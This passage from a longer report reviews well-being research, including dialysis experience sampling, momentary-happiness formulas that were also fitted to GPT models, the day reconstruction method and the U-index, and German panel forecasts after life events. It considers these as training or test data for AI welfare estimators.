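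The estimated effect of dialysis would be even further off in relative terms. The controls thought that going from their typical week to dialysis would lower their mood by 1.05 points, eight times the measured difference between the groups. A rough 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.06 to 0.32, so the imagined effect is more than three times its upper limit.

The wrong sign matters most when an estimator adds up welfare over time. If 0 is neutral and life on dialysis scores −0.38, every extra year on dialysis lowers the total. An estimator that maximised only this total would count withholding dialysis as an improvement, even though dialysis keeps patients alive. With the patients' own ratings, every extra year raises the total.

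A model trained on rankings would learn a less obvious version of the mistake. Raters would rank good health above dialysis, and they may well be right. But they would make errors when comparing dialysis with something in between, such as a lonely but healthy life with an average mood of 0.2. Even if they judged that life correctly, they would rank it above dialysis, while the patients' reports imply the opposite.

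To prompt people to think about adaptation, Riis and colleagues told most of the controls to imagine having been on dialysis for at least a year, or for as long as their matched patient if that was longer. These controls still predicted −0.35. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, attribute such errors partly to people underestimating adaptation and partly to a focusing illusion, in which whatever people are thinking about seems more important than it is. Riis and colleagues favour the first explanation and cite studies that make the focusing illusion a less plausible cause for health. A smaller part of the error may come from the controls' general pessimism about mood, since they underestimated even their own mood over the week by 0.23.

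Hiring patients as raters would solve only part of the problem. They were accurate about their mood on dialysis, but they thought it would average 1.16 if they had never been ill, whereas the healthy people averaged 0.83. Riis and colleagues suspect that patients imagine the joy of recovering and mistake it for how it feels to be healthy all the time. So people are the best raters of their own situation, but even they are unreliable about how they would feel in a different one.

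### Could the patients' ratings be misleading?

Patients might have lower standards and tap "slightly pleasant" in moments a healthy person would call neutral. Riis and colleagues can't rule this out, but they doubt it. In related research, the gap between patients and the public was larger on scales with clearly defined points, and it persisted on scales that don't allow this kind of recalibration. Those studies were about quality of life, so they support the mood ratings only indirectly.

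To explain the whole error, the patients' answers would have to be more than one button too high on average. Kahneman and colleagues argue that the neutral point is distinctive enough to compare across people with some confidence, much as people can tell when water feels neither hot nor cold. If that's right, different standards might change how far above zero the patients' average is, but not whether it is above zero. There is some reason for doubt, because the patients reported exactly as much tiredness as the controls, even though many of those who declined to take part said their treatment left them too tired to fill in a short questionnaire. Either the patients who took part were unusually energetic, or they judged tiredness by a different standard.

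The sample was also small and selective. With 49 pairs, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and they may have been the more cheerful ones. To check this, Riis and colleagues asked patients who had declined to take part to rate their average mood, which came to 0.74. Patients who started the study but didn't finish it averaged 0.69 on the prompts they did answer. These checks are reassuring, though they also leave out the patients who were too tired for the questionnaire.

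Missed beeps can't explain the result either. The patients answered 72% of the beeps, and even if they had felt "very unpleasant" at every one they missed, their average would have been about −0.06, still well above what the controls predicted.

A better objection is that the study didn't observe anyone adapting. It has no measurements from before the patients fell ill or from their first weeks on dialysis, and the patients' mood didn't correlate with their years of treatment. Riis and colleagues point out that many patients would have had symptoms long before dialysis began, so most of the adapting may already have happened. This matters for a welfare estimator mainly at the start of treatment, since a score of 0.70 may be right for someone three years in but much too high for someone in their first week.

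Other conditions may be different. Riis and colleagues think there are undoubtedly circumstances to which people can't adapt, and suggest that data on patients' moods might change the priority given to, say, paraplegia and depression. Low mood is part of depression, so it would be surprising if people with depression were as happy as everyone else. A developer therefore couldn't correct imagined labels by adding 1.08 to the label for every illness, and would need measurements for each condition.

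Mood also isn't the only thing people care about. Riis and colleagues agree that people may fear illness because it threatens their achievements or identity, and they don't treat their result as a reason to stop researching kidney disease. They reply that if mood matters at all, people who exaggerate the effect of illness on mood will make worse decisions. This seems right, but 0.70 is still a label only for mood, so a developer who wants to score welfare as a whole has to get the rest from another source.

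### A formula for momentary happiness

Momentary reports can also show what changes people's feelings from one minute to the next. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people make 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. They started with £20 and finished with an average of £28.51, but they were no happier at the end than at the beginning.

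The formula that best fitted their ratings was

happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

where each sum covers all the choices j up to the current one, t. CR is the amount received from a certain option. EV is the expected value of a gamble, meaning its average payout. RPE is the surprise, or the actual payout minus EV. The constant w₀ is the person's baseline, the other weights show how strongly each influence counts, and γ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. With the average γ of 0.61, £1 received five choices ago has only 0.61⁵, or 8%, of the effect of £1 received just now.

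*Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 50 people in Belgium. On a happiness scale from 0 to 100, the estimated weights were 14 points per euro for CR, 6 for EV and 15 for RPE. A gamble with equal chances of paying nothing or €0.40 has an EV of €0.20. By these estimates, if someone takes the gamble and wins, the surprise (RPE) is +€0.20 and their happiness rises by 6 × 0.2 + 15 × 0.2 = 4.2 points. If they get nothing, the surprise is −€0.20 and their happiness falls by 1.8 points, although they have lost no money.

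A sentence like "I won 40 cents" isn't enough to predict how the winner feels. The same win feels worse to someone who expected more, and scenarios written for training data often don't mention what the narrator expected.

Rutledge and colleagues suggest that the same process could help explain adaptation, because people's expectations catch up with lasting changes. Taken literally, the Belgian weights imply that an improvement adds 15 points per euro when it is a complete surprise but only 6 once people fully expect it, so 60% of the effect would fade. But the prizes in the original experiment were £3 at most, so extending the formula to kidney failure would be rash.

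The pattern holds up well within the gambling task. The original formula explained 47% of the variation in people's ratings, and the same pattern appeared among 18,420 people who played a phone version. In the Belgian replication the formula explained 54%, but it wasn't clearly better than several rivals, and it was the best of nine models for only a quarter of the participants. The forgetting factor was also higher, at 0.81, possibly because participants could see their total earnings for most of the task. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues warn that the formula depends on a choice between a guaranteed option and a gamble, which real decisions may not offer.

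The surprises that affect happiness can depend on the task. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people bet on races between two cars and learn from the results which car was more likely to win. Their happiness followed how surprising their car's win or loss was, and the size of the prize added little. An estimator built on the 2014 formula would have given the money too much weight.

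### Fitting the formula to language models

In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a text version of the gambling task to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, all now old models. Each model played 30 sessions of 90 choices and regularly rated its own happiness from 0 to 100. The researchers fitted the formula to these ratings and compared the results with those of 747 people.

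The models' ratings rose after gains and fell after losses, and the weights on certain rewards, expectations and surprises didn't differ significantly from those of people. There were two clear differences. All four models had a higher baseline than people, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a higher forgetting factor, which means that earlier outcomes affected their ratings for longer. (Wang and colleagues call this factor "affective decay", but a higher value means slower fading.)

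Both differences would cause errors if a developer used such ratings in place of people's reports. A baseline that is too high shifts the neutral point, so some bad situations would get scores that look good. If a model with a longer memory rated the episodes of a day in sequence, a bad morning might lower its rating of the evening more than it would lower a person's. However, the models were rating their own happiness, as in Marks and Vollberg's experiments. The data from the 747 people would be a good test of whether models can predict a particular person's ratings.

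### Training on moments, or testing with them

Experience sampling measures how people feel in daily life more directly than any other kind of self-report. Single answers are noisy, but averages over a week and across a group are much steadier. Answers are easier to compare between people than life satisfaction scores because the scale has a neutral point, though patients and healthy people may still use the rest of the scale differently.

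Experience sampling doesn't isolate causes by itself. The dialysis study compared different people, and matching them on age, sex, race and education still leaves many other differences. Researchers can solve this problem when they control what happens, as in the gambling task, where chance decided who won. They can't randomly assign kidney failure, so the best they could do is follow people from before they fall ill. They also can't sample moods under a treatment that nobody has had yet.

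The biggest obstacle to training a model on these ratings is the amount and kind of data. The 49 patients gave about 1,900 answers, all about life with one condition in one part of Michigan. Payments to participants came to roughly a dollar per answer. The prompts also didn't ask what people were doing. A model that learns to score descriptions needs a description for each rating, so developers would have to add that question, which would make the prompts more of a nuisance.

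Even this small dataset can be used to test an estimator. A developer could calibrate the estimator to the −2 to +2 scale on other data, give it the dialysis scenario and compare its score with the patients' average. A score near 0.7 would match the patients' reports, while a negative score would suggest that the estimator had learned healthy people's mistake.

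## A day in episodes: the day reconstruction study of working women in Texas

In day reconstruction, people report what they were doing in each episode of the previous day and how they felt. The dialysis study lacked these descriptions of activities. Kahneman, Krueger, Schkade, Schwarz and Stone introduced the method in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (*Science*, 2004), a study of 909 employed women in Texas.

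### From diary to ratings

The women worked through four packets of questions at a central location and received $75 each, as Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009) report in *National Time Accounting*. The first packet included a question about life satisfaction, placed early so that the rest of the survey couldn't influence the answer.

In the second packet, each woman wrote a diary of the previous day. The instructions, published by Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004) in *The Day Reconstruction Method (DRM)*, were to think of the day as a series of episodes, like scenes in a film. She gave each episode a short name, such as "commuting to work", and noted when it began and ended. Most episodes last between 15 minutes and two hours. A new one might start when she went somewhere else, changed activity or met someone different.

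The third packet asked about each episode. Each woman ticked what she had been doing from a list of 16 activities (or wrote in another), whether she was at home, at work or elsewhere, and whom she was with. She then rated 12 feelings, including happy, worried, frustrated and "criticized/put down", from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Kahneman and colleagues advise researchers to keep these questions in a separate envelope until the diary is finished, because people who know the questions in advance may reconstruct the day differently. The full set of packets takes 45 to 75 minutes to complete.

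Because the form records clock times, researchers can weight each rating by how long the episode lasted. If episode j lasted hⱼ hours and got a rating of rⱼ, the day's average is

average = Σ hⱼrⱼ / Σ hⱼ

This gets around people's neglect of duration, because they only have to remember when things started and stopped.

### What the women reported

The researchers picked 535 of the women at random from a list of licensed drivers. The other 374 were nurses, telemarketers and teachers. The average age was 38 and the average income was nearly $55,000, according to HealthDay's *Experimental Diaries Give Insight Into Well-Being*.

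In the randomly chosen group, happiness averaged 3.74 out of 6 for work, 3.84 for commuting, 4.06 for childcare, 4.10 for housework, 4.32 for watching television, 4.48 for socialising and 4.77 for exercise. The Washington Times (2004) reported that intimate relations had the study's highest score for positive feelings, at 5.10, followed by socialising at 4.59.

The childcare figure surprised people at the time. Schwarz told the newspaper that time with children included some of the women's best moments and some of their worst, which an average can't show. The figure also conflicts with how people rate childcare in general. Krueger and colleagues asked 252 other women in Texas how much they liked 13 activities, without mentioning any particular day. Childcare came second, but in the diaries it came ninth for enjoyment. Socialising after work came seventh in the general survey and first in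 the diaries. The two rankings still correlated at 0.69, and the samples were small, so the exact positions don't mean much.

Krueger and colleagues explain such gaps by how people produce their answers. People consult the same general beliefs about an activity whether they are saying how they usually feel during it or predicting how they will feel. The two answers therefore tend to agree even when both are wrong about the experience. In one study they cite, drivers of luxury cars said they generally felt much better at the wheel than drivers of economy cars did. Their ratings of specific episodes were better only when they were driving for fun, which was 2% of the time.

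Crowd workers who rank a commute in a luxury car against one in a cheap car would probably make the same mistake as the drivers, and filtering for agreement wouldn't remove it.

### The share of unpleasant time

An average of ratings depends on how each person uses the scale. Krueger and colleagues propose a measure that depends on this much less, the U-index, which is the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. An episode counts as unpleasant if the highest rating for any negative feeling is above the highest rating for any positive one. For one person,

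U = Σ Iⱼhⱼ / Σ hⱼ

where Iⱼ is 1 if episode j was unpleasant and 0 otherwise. The U-index of a group is the average of its members' figures.

Here is an invented day, in which happiness is always the strongest positive feeling:

| Episode | Hours | Happy | Strongest negative feeling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakfast with family | 1 | 5 | Worried, 1 |
| Driving to work | 1 | 2 | Frustrated, 4 |
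| Working | 7 | 2 | Worried, 2 |
| Meeting with the boss | 1 | 1 | Criticised, 5 |
| Dinner with friends | 2 | 5 | Hassled, 1 |
| Watching television | 4 | 4 | None, 0 |

The drive and the meeting are unpleasant and take up 2 of the 16 hours, so the U-index is 12.5%. The average happiness, weighted by duration, is 48/16 = 3.0.

Suppose another woman has the same feelings but avoids high numbers, and writes 3 wherever the first woman writes 4 or 5. Her average happiness falls to 2.4, but her U-index is still 12.5%, because the order of the feelings within each episode is the same. The U-index stays the same only if she treats positive and negative feelings alike. Someone who readily admits to being happy but plays down anger will have a U-index that is too low.

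The drawback of this robustness is that the U-index ignores intensity. The meeting, rated 5 against 1, counts no more per hour than an episode rated 3 against 2. Krueger and colleagues compare this to a poverty rate, which doesn't show how far below the poverty line people are. This is a serious loss for a welfare estimator, because a model trained only to predict the U-index could give an hour at a funeral the same score as an hour in slow traffic. The measure can also change abruptly near the threshold. If the woman had rated her worry at work a 3, all seven hours would have counted as unpleasant and the U-index would have jumped to 56%.

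### Remembered yesterday, rated in the moment

The women rated their feelings from memory a day later. The first evidence that these ratings are accurate came from comparing them with those of other people, who had been prompted during the day to report how they felt at that moment. Both groups were least tired around noon. Krueger and colleagues consider this a good test because people might expect tiredness to build steadily through the day, and women who relied on that expectation instead of their memories would have missed the dip.

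Comparing day reconstruction with ecological momentary assessment in the same people is a stronger test. Dockray and colleagues did this with 94 working women in *A Comparison of Affect Ratings Obtained with Ecological Momentary Assessment* (2010) and judged day reconstruction reasonably reliable for measuring both the intensity of feelings and how they vary over a day. Women's averages on the two methods correlated at 0.58 to 0.90 after a correction for noise, according to *Prevalence of Suicidal Ideation and Its Association with Positive Affect*.

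Krueger and colleagues describe a similar comparison that Krueger and Stone ran with 168 workers in New York State. A handheld computer prompted the workers six times a day for three days. The day after each day of prompts, interviewers asked about three randomly chosen 15-minute intervals. This was a telephone version of day reconstruction, and the full questionnaire might do better or worse. By chance, 105 of the intervals coincided with a prompt. For those moments, the remembered and immediate ratings correlated at only 0.41 for happiness and 0.54 for pain. But each person's average ratings correlated at 0.75 for happiness and 0.86 for pain, and the two methods' U-indexes for seven common activities correlated at 0.83.

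A developer could therefore trust these data to show which activities feel better, but not how someone felt at a particular moment. This noise is tolerable when training a model on thousands of labels, but it limits validation against single moments.

Memory could also distort the averages if people's beliefs about an activity influence what they recall. *Just how miserable is work?*, a meta-analysis, found some sign of this. In studies with momentary prompts, positive feelings were 0.09 standard deviations stronger at work than outside it, a difference that could be due to chance. In day reconstruction studies, they were 0.33 standard deviations weaker at work. People who think of work as a chore may remember it as less enjoyable than it was. But this comparison is between different studies, and the difference between the methods was statistically significant only after the researchers removed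 an outlier. In the New York study, where the same people used both methods, work was unpleasant 15.7% of the time according to the prompts and 15.6% according to recall.

People's mood when they answer seems to affect their ratings of the previous day less than their reported life satisfaction. In a larger telephone survey, women reported lower life satisfaction if it was raining on the day of the interview, but that day's rain had no significant effect on their ratings of the day before.

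### Scenarios with lived labels

One line of a day reconstruction might read "commuting, alone, 7:40 to 8:20; happy 2, frustrated 4". Without the ratings, this is a short description of a situation, much like a scenario in ETHICS. The ratings serve as labels and come from the woman who made the commute, whereas the labels in ETHICS come from raters imagining a typical American.

A developer could keep the same training rule. Any two episodes from one person's day form a pair, and the one with the higher rating is preferred. The six episodes in the invented day form 15 pairs, or 13 after dropping two ties in happiness. If each of the 909 women had recorded 12 episodes, there would be about 60,000 pairs, more than twice as many as in ETHICS, although pairs from one day overlap and so contain less information than the same number of separate pairs. Comparing episodes within one person's day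 also removes most of the effect of differences in how people use the rating scale.

These data also help to set the missing zero point. The U-index separates pleasant from unpleasant episodes, so a developer could find the score at which an episode is equally likely to be either and treat that score as zero.

Researchers could collect plenty of such data. *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience* used a shortened questionnaire with 47,222 adults in seven countries, including China, Ghana and Mexico. Krueger and colleagues designed their telephone version, the Princeton Affect and Time Survey, so that the American government could add the questions to its main time-use survey. The 3,982 people surveyed in 2006 each described a whole day and rated six feelings for up to three intervals, which produced 11,781 rated episodes.

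The descriptions are the weak part of the data, because a model can't learn the difference between two situations that are described identically. A woman's diary may explain exactly why a dinner was awful, but she keeps it, and researchers get only the boxes she ticked. Kahneman and colleagues promise that nobody else will read the diary so that she can include details she wouldn't share. Krueger and colleagues point out that the survey data don't distinguish dinner at McDonald's from dinner at the French Laundry, an expensive restaurant in California. In the ETHICS pair about the interfering mother, both dates would appear as socialising away from home with a relative and someone else, perhaps with an extra tick for being on the phone.

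The obvious fix is to ask people for an extra sentence about each episode that they are willing to share. This would make the survey longer and lose some of the most private episodes, but the descriptions would be much closer to the ones an AI adviser has to judge.

The label for a situation also depends on the person in it. In the telephone survey, 27.1% of the time women spent with their parents was unpleasant, compared with 7.2% for men. For time with their children, the figures were 17.7% and 10.2%. Differences in what men and women do with their relatives explain only part of this. A model trained only on the Texas women could therefore be quite wrong about fathers.

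### Choices and rare events

People aren't randomly assigned to their activities, so a high rating for exercise may partly reflect the kind of people who exercise. Krueger and colleagues could check this in the telephone survey because most people rated several episodes. They recalculated the U-index after removing each person's own average, which in effect compares people only with themselves:

| Activity | Rated episodes | U-index | U-index, comparing people with themselves |
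| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sports and exercise | 321 | 7.4% | 11.9% |
| Socialising | 528 | 13.5% | 13.0% |
| Childcare | 376 | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Watching television | 1,946 | 18.1% | 15.7% |
| Travel | 1,150 | 20.7% | 19.8% |
| Working | 1,671 | 26.9% | 28.8% |
| Receiving medical care | 77 | 29.0% | 22.6% |
| Caring for an adult | 67 | 33.8% | 32.0% |

Adjusting for how people feel during the rest of the day hardly changes the ratings of most activities. Medical care appears noticeably less unpleasant after the adjustment, because people who receive it also tend to feel worse at other times that day. Comparing pairs of episodes from the same day would correct for this in the same way.

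They wouldn't correct for choices that depend on how someone feels at the time. In the survey, happiness was already rising before people began to exercise, and it declined gradually afterwards. Some of the good mood during exercise may therefore have other causes. Some of the benefit also falls in later episodes, and a model that scores each episode separately would count it toward dinner or the drive home.

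Grave events are a bigger gap, because ordinary days contain few of them. Medical care and caring for an adult together make up about 1% of the rated episodes, and medical care includes routine check-ups as well as cancer diagnoses. The Texas study included only women with jobs, which excludes most people too ill to work. A general survey would need about ten million episodes to collect a hundred examples of an event that takes up one episode in 100,000. It would be far cheaper to recruit people who are going through such events, as Riis and colleagues did at dialysis centres, and ask them to reconstruct their days.

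Episode ratings also don't capture everything people consider when they judge their lives. In the randomly chosen part of the Texas sample, the balance of a woman's positive and negative feelings correlated with her life satisfaction at 0.44. Krueger and colleagues estimate that the correlation would be around 0.70 without measurement noise, which means differences in average feelings account for about half of the differences in life satisfaction.

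## Forecasts and later life satisfaction after bereavement, job loss, disability and marriage

Surveys that ask the same people every year how satisfied they are with their lives can show how they fare in the years after a bereavement or layoff, which a one-day diary can't. For 14 years, one German survey also asked people how satisfied they expected to be five years later. Comparing those forecasts with the later answers shows how well people predict their own adaptation. Developers could also use the yearly answers to test welfare estimators.

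### Three ways to ask about a whole life

Interviewers for the German survey, the Socio-Economic Panel, ask "How satisfied are you with your life, all things considered?" The score is the person's answer on a scale from 0 ("completely dissatisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied").

The Cantril ladder, devised by the psychologist Hadley Cantril, also runs from 0 to 10. People picture a ladder with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom, and say which step they are on now. Gallup uses this question in its World Poll, and the World Happiness Report ranks countries by the answers. Because each person defines both ends, someone content with a modest life but able to imagine a much grander one might give a 9 for satisfaction and a 6 on the ladder. A developer who combined the two kinds of answer in one training set would therefore be mixing different units.

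The Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, has five statements, including "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, and researchers add the ratings to get a score from 5 to 35. This total contains less noise than a single rating would. Some of the statements cover a person's whole life so far, though, so the total may respond slowly to a recent change.

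### Weather, mood and real events

In 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people rated their lives higher when an interviewer phoned on a sunny day than on a rainy one. The difference disappeared if the interviewer first asked about the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people use their current mood as evidence about their whole lives, unless something reminds them that the mood has another cause. If the effect were large, life satisfaction would be a poor anchor for an estimator.

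Later tests suggest that the effect is small. In 2013, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared daily weather with the life satisfaction reported by more than a million Americans, and found no relationship for most weather conditions and tiny ones for the rest. In 2017, Stevie Yap and colleagues published nine attempts to reproduce the influence of mood, and mostly found small effects or none. Marie Connolly did find in 2013 that women in the Princeton Affect and Time Survey reported lower life satisfaction on rainy days, so the original claim may not be entirely wrong. But rain is as likely to fall on widowed people as on married people, so in a large sample it adds noise without biasing the comparison between them.

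There is also positive evidence that the answers track something real. Leann Schneider and Ulrich Schimmack combined 44 samples in 2009 and found that people's ratings of their own wellbeing correlated at 0.42 with ratings by people who knew them. Passing moods also wouldn't produce the pattern in the German data. Average life satisfaction falls by more than a point in the year after a spouse dies, and it is already down by almost half a point in the year before, when many of the spouses were presumably ill.

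### Forecasting one's own satisfaction

From 1991 to 2004, the German interviewers followed the life satisfaction question by asking, "And how do you think you will feel in five years?" People answered on the same scale. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2019) uses these answers to study six events: widowhood, unemployment, disability, marriage, separation and divorce. Their 2017 working paper gives the detailed figures. The largest samples contain over 180,000 observations, where each observation is one person's answers in one year.

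People interviewed shortly after a spouse's death predicted an average life satisfaction of 5.80 for five years later, and widowed people's actual average five years after the death was 6.84. This difference of more than a point is misleading because most widowed people are old, and older people tend to forecast too low whatever happens to them. The people in this group were already forecasting a decline before their spouses died.

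To remove such differences, Odermatt and Stutzer fitted the equation

LSᵢₜ = αᵢ + Σⱼ θⱼEʲᵢₜ + β′Xᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where LS is the life satisfaction of person i in year t. Eʲ is 1 if the event happened j years ago and 0 otherwise (negative values of j stand for years before the event). The number θⱼ is therefore the average change in satisfaction j years after the event, compared with the same people's answers from more than three years before it. The constant αᵢ, called a fixed effect, is different for each person and absorbs anything stable about them, such as lifelong optimism. X holds other influences, including age, calendar year, region and household income, and ε is whatever remains unexplained.

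They then fitted the same equation to the forecasts. The forecast error is the change people predicted in the first interview after the event, minus the change that actually occurred five to six years after the event. The newly widowed predicted they would be 0.617 points below their old level. They were actually 0.017 points above it, so the error is −0.617 − 0.017 = −0.634.

### Errors by event

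| Event | Actual change, first year | Forecast change, five years on | Actual change, five years on | Forecast error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Widowhood | −1.241 | −0.617 | +0.017 | −0.634 |
| Unemployment | −0.818 | −0.375 | −0.161 | −0.214 |
| Unemployment after a plant closure | −1.083 | −0.630 | −0.136 | −0.494 |
| Disability | −0.648 | −0.491 | −0.291 | −0.200 |
| Marriage | +0.345 | +0.202 | +0.069 | +0.134 |
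| Separation | −0.598 | +0.045 | −0.001 | +0.046 |
| Divorce | −0.266 | +0.104 | −0.035 | +0.139 |

The newly widowed expected to recover only about halfway, but on average their satisfaction was back at its old level by the fourth year. Odermatt and Stutzer calculate the share of the recovery that people failed to foresee by dividing the forecast error by the actual recovery. This share was 50% for widowhood (0.634/1.258), 33% for unemployment and 56% for disability.

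People who are becoming gloomier might be more likely to lose their jobs, and their pessimism would then reflect their gloom rather than a misjudgment of unemployment. Odermatt and Stutzer therefore looked separately at 358 people who lost their jobs because a plant closed, which has little to do with any one worker's outlook. These workers' error was more than twice as large, so self-selection doesn't explain the result.

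The evidence for the other events is weaker. The errors for disability and marriage were significant only at the 10% level. The error for marriage shrank to about a third of its size when Odermatt and Stutzer kept only people who had given both a forecast and an answer five years later. *Happiness research* (2019), the University of Basel's press release about the study, nevertheless uses newlyweds as its first example of misprediction.

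Separated people forecast their later life satisfaction about right on average, though the margin of error is wide. The result for divorce is hard to interpret because German law requires couples to live apart for at least a year first. Satisfaction was lowest in the year before the divorce, probably largely because of the separation.

All these forecasts came from people who had already lived with the event for up to a year. Someone who rates a scenario about widowhood usually has less experience to draw on, and the forecasts of the healthy people who imagined life on dialysis were much less accurate.

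### New partners, new jobs and changed scales

A widow who expects to stay miserable could be wrong because she doesn't foresee getting used to living alone, or because she doesn't foresee meeting a new partner. If the recovery came from remarriage, a welfare estimator's high score for "widowed five years ago, still single" would be a mistake.

To separate the two explanations, Odermatt and Stutzer looked at people who were still widowed five years later. Nobody in this group had been too pessimistic about finding a new spouse, because none of them had found one. Their error was nevertheless −0.627, almost the same as for all widowed people. People whose disability hadn't improved also underestimated their later satisfaction, by 0.323 points. Underestimated adaptation is therefore probably the main cause in both cases. (People who turn especially pessimistic after a death might be less likely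 to remarry, which would distort this test, but Odermatt and Stutzer found no sign of it in their limited data.)

By contrast, people who stayed unemployed for five years showed no adaptation, and if anything, their forecasts had been too optimistic, though the group was very small. The recovery in the table therefore seems to come largely from finding work. An estimator should score "lost his job five years ago" quite differently depending on whether he has a new job.

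The error could also arise because people start using the scale differently. A widow might call her life a 7 after five years because she has lowered her standards, although she feels no better than when she called it a 6. A change in standards at the time of the event can't explain the error, because the forecast and the later report both come after the event and would be affected equally. Only a gradual change over the following five years that people didn't anticipate could do so.

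Odermatt and Stutzer tested for such a change with another question from the survey, which asked people how satisfied they had been a year earlier. Someone who rates this year and last year in one interview presumably uses the same standard for both. If standards had been falling, people would look back on a year they had originally rated 5 and rate it higher, say 5.5. The original and retrospective ratings didn't differ significantly after widowhood or unemployment. This is reassuring but not decisive, since errors of memory could hide a slow drift in standards. The test wasn't useful for disability or marriage, because the people with the necessary answers showed no systematic adjustment for a changing scale to explain.

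The interviewers always asked about current satisfaction first, so people may have simply based their forecasts on the number they had just given. Odermatt and Stutzer reply that this should have produced similar errors after every event that changed satisfaction, including separation, where they found none. People may also have felt it was improper to tell an interviewer they'd soon be over a spouse's death, but the errors were about the same size among the third of respondents who filled in the questionnaire alone.

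People may learn from experience, as forecast errors tended to be smaller for those marrying or losing a job for the second time. Few people are widowed more than once, so few can learn to predict the effects of widowhood this way.

### Does the question create the error?

The impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how much events will affect one's feelings. In a typical experiment, researchers ask people to imagine an event, such as their candidate losing an election, and to predict how happy they'll feel "in general" some days later. After the event, the researchers ask how happy people feel in general, without mentioning the event. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) argues that many people take the first question to be about how they'll feel when they think of the event. If so, they answer two different questions, and the difference between their answers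 looks like a bad forecast.

Feelings about an event can differ greatly from feelings in general. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people recorded their moods in electronic diaries before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few months after the attacks, their everyday moods were no different from before, but when asked how they felt about the attacks, they reported intense fear, sadness and anger.

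Levine and colleagues tested their idea on 394 students before and after the 2008 American presidential election. McCain supporters expected to be very unhappy if Obama won. When later asked how happy they were in general, they reported being 1.44 standard deviations happier than predicted, but when asked how happy they were about Obama's election, they were about as unhappy as predicted. In a separate survey, at least three quarters of students who saw the "in general" wording said they had taken it to be about the election.

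They also tried to make the question clearer. Before an exam, some students first predicted how they would feel about a disappointing grade, then whether it would affect their overall mood, and then how happy they would be in general. Among students who got a disappointing grade, this reduced the average error from 1.94 points to 0.63 on a scale from 1 to 9. Misunderstanding the question seems to account for much, but not all, of the error.

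Levine and colleagues combined 84 earlier studies. People had overestimated an event's effect on their feelings by 0.80 standard deviations when researchers asked about their general feelings after a delay. The overestimate was 0.37 when researchers asked about feelings toward the event itself after a delay, and −0.01 when they asked about those feelings immediately.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected that the analysis left out many contrary studies, classified studies badly, miscoded some and included experiments designed to reduce the bias. With their corrections, the figure for delayed questions about the event rises from 0.37 to 0.53, and the figure for immediate questions from −0.01 to 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies. If these figures are right, people also exaggerate how they'll feel about the event itself.

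Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, stood by their coding and ran another experiment. People who read a summary of an article about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article, averaging 4.92 out of 9. Those who rated their feelings immediately after reading it averaged 4.33, which wasn't significantly different. After a two-minute neutral video, the average was only 2.93. Wilson and Gilbert had treated such short delays as immediate. Levine and colleagues think this explains some of the errors the two research teams disagree about.

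The dispute is mostly about how people feel while they are thinking about an event. Both sides accept that people overestimate its effect on their general wellbeing, which life satisfaction comes closer to measuring. The German interviewers asked for the forecast and the later report in equally general terms, and neither question mentioned a death or a job loss. In five of the years, they asked about changes in the family just before the satisfaction questions, which made no significant difference to the forecasts. The misunderstanding that Levine and colleagues describe is therefore unlikely to explain the results for widowhood, though newly widowed people may have been thinking about their loss without being prompted.

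The misunderstanding is a bigger problem for scenario labels. A crowd worker who reads "My husband died five years ago" and ranks it as very unpleasant may be accurately reporting how it feels to think about the death, but the ranking would be a bad estimate of how the widow's life is going.

### A life-event test for estimators

The estimates from the German panel can serve as a test set. For each event, the developer writes a description of a person before the event and several descriptions of the same person at different times after it, has the estimator score them, and compares the changes with these:

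| Years since the event | 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Widowhood | −1.24 | −0.48 | −0.20 | −0.03 | +0.04 | +0.02 | −1.89 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.46 | −0.30 | −0.22 | −0.21 | −0.16 | −2.16 |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.47 | −0.46 | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.29 | −2.77 |
| Marriage | +0.35 | +0.15 | +0.10 | +0.13 | +0.15 | +0.07 | +0.94 |

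(The totals add up the unrounded estimates.) Widowhood is the worst event in the first year, but over six years the loss is larger for disability (2.77 WELLBYs) than for widowhood (1.89). The gap between these totals could partly be chance, because only a few hundred people were left in each group by the sixth year. An estimator that treated every loss as permanent would put widowhood at six times its first-year effect, or 7.45 WELLBYs, which is far too high. The widowhood figures cover only the surviving spouse and don't include what the person who died has lost.

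A model trained on pleasantness rankings has an arbitrary zero and unit, so its scores can't be compared with these numbers directly. The developer can compare the share of the first-year effect that remains k years later:

share remaining = [U(k years after) − U(before)] / [U(first year) − U(before)]

The subtraction removes the zero point and the division removes the unit.

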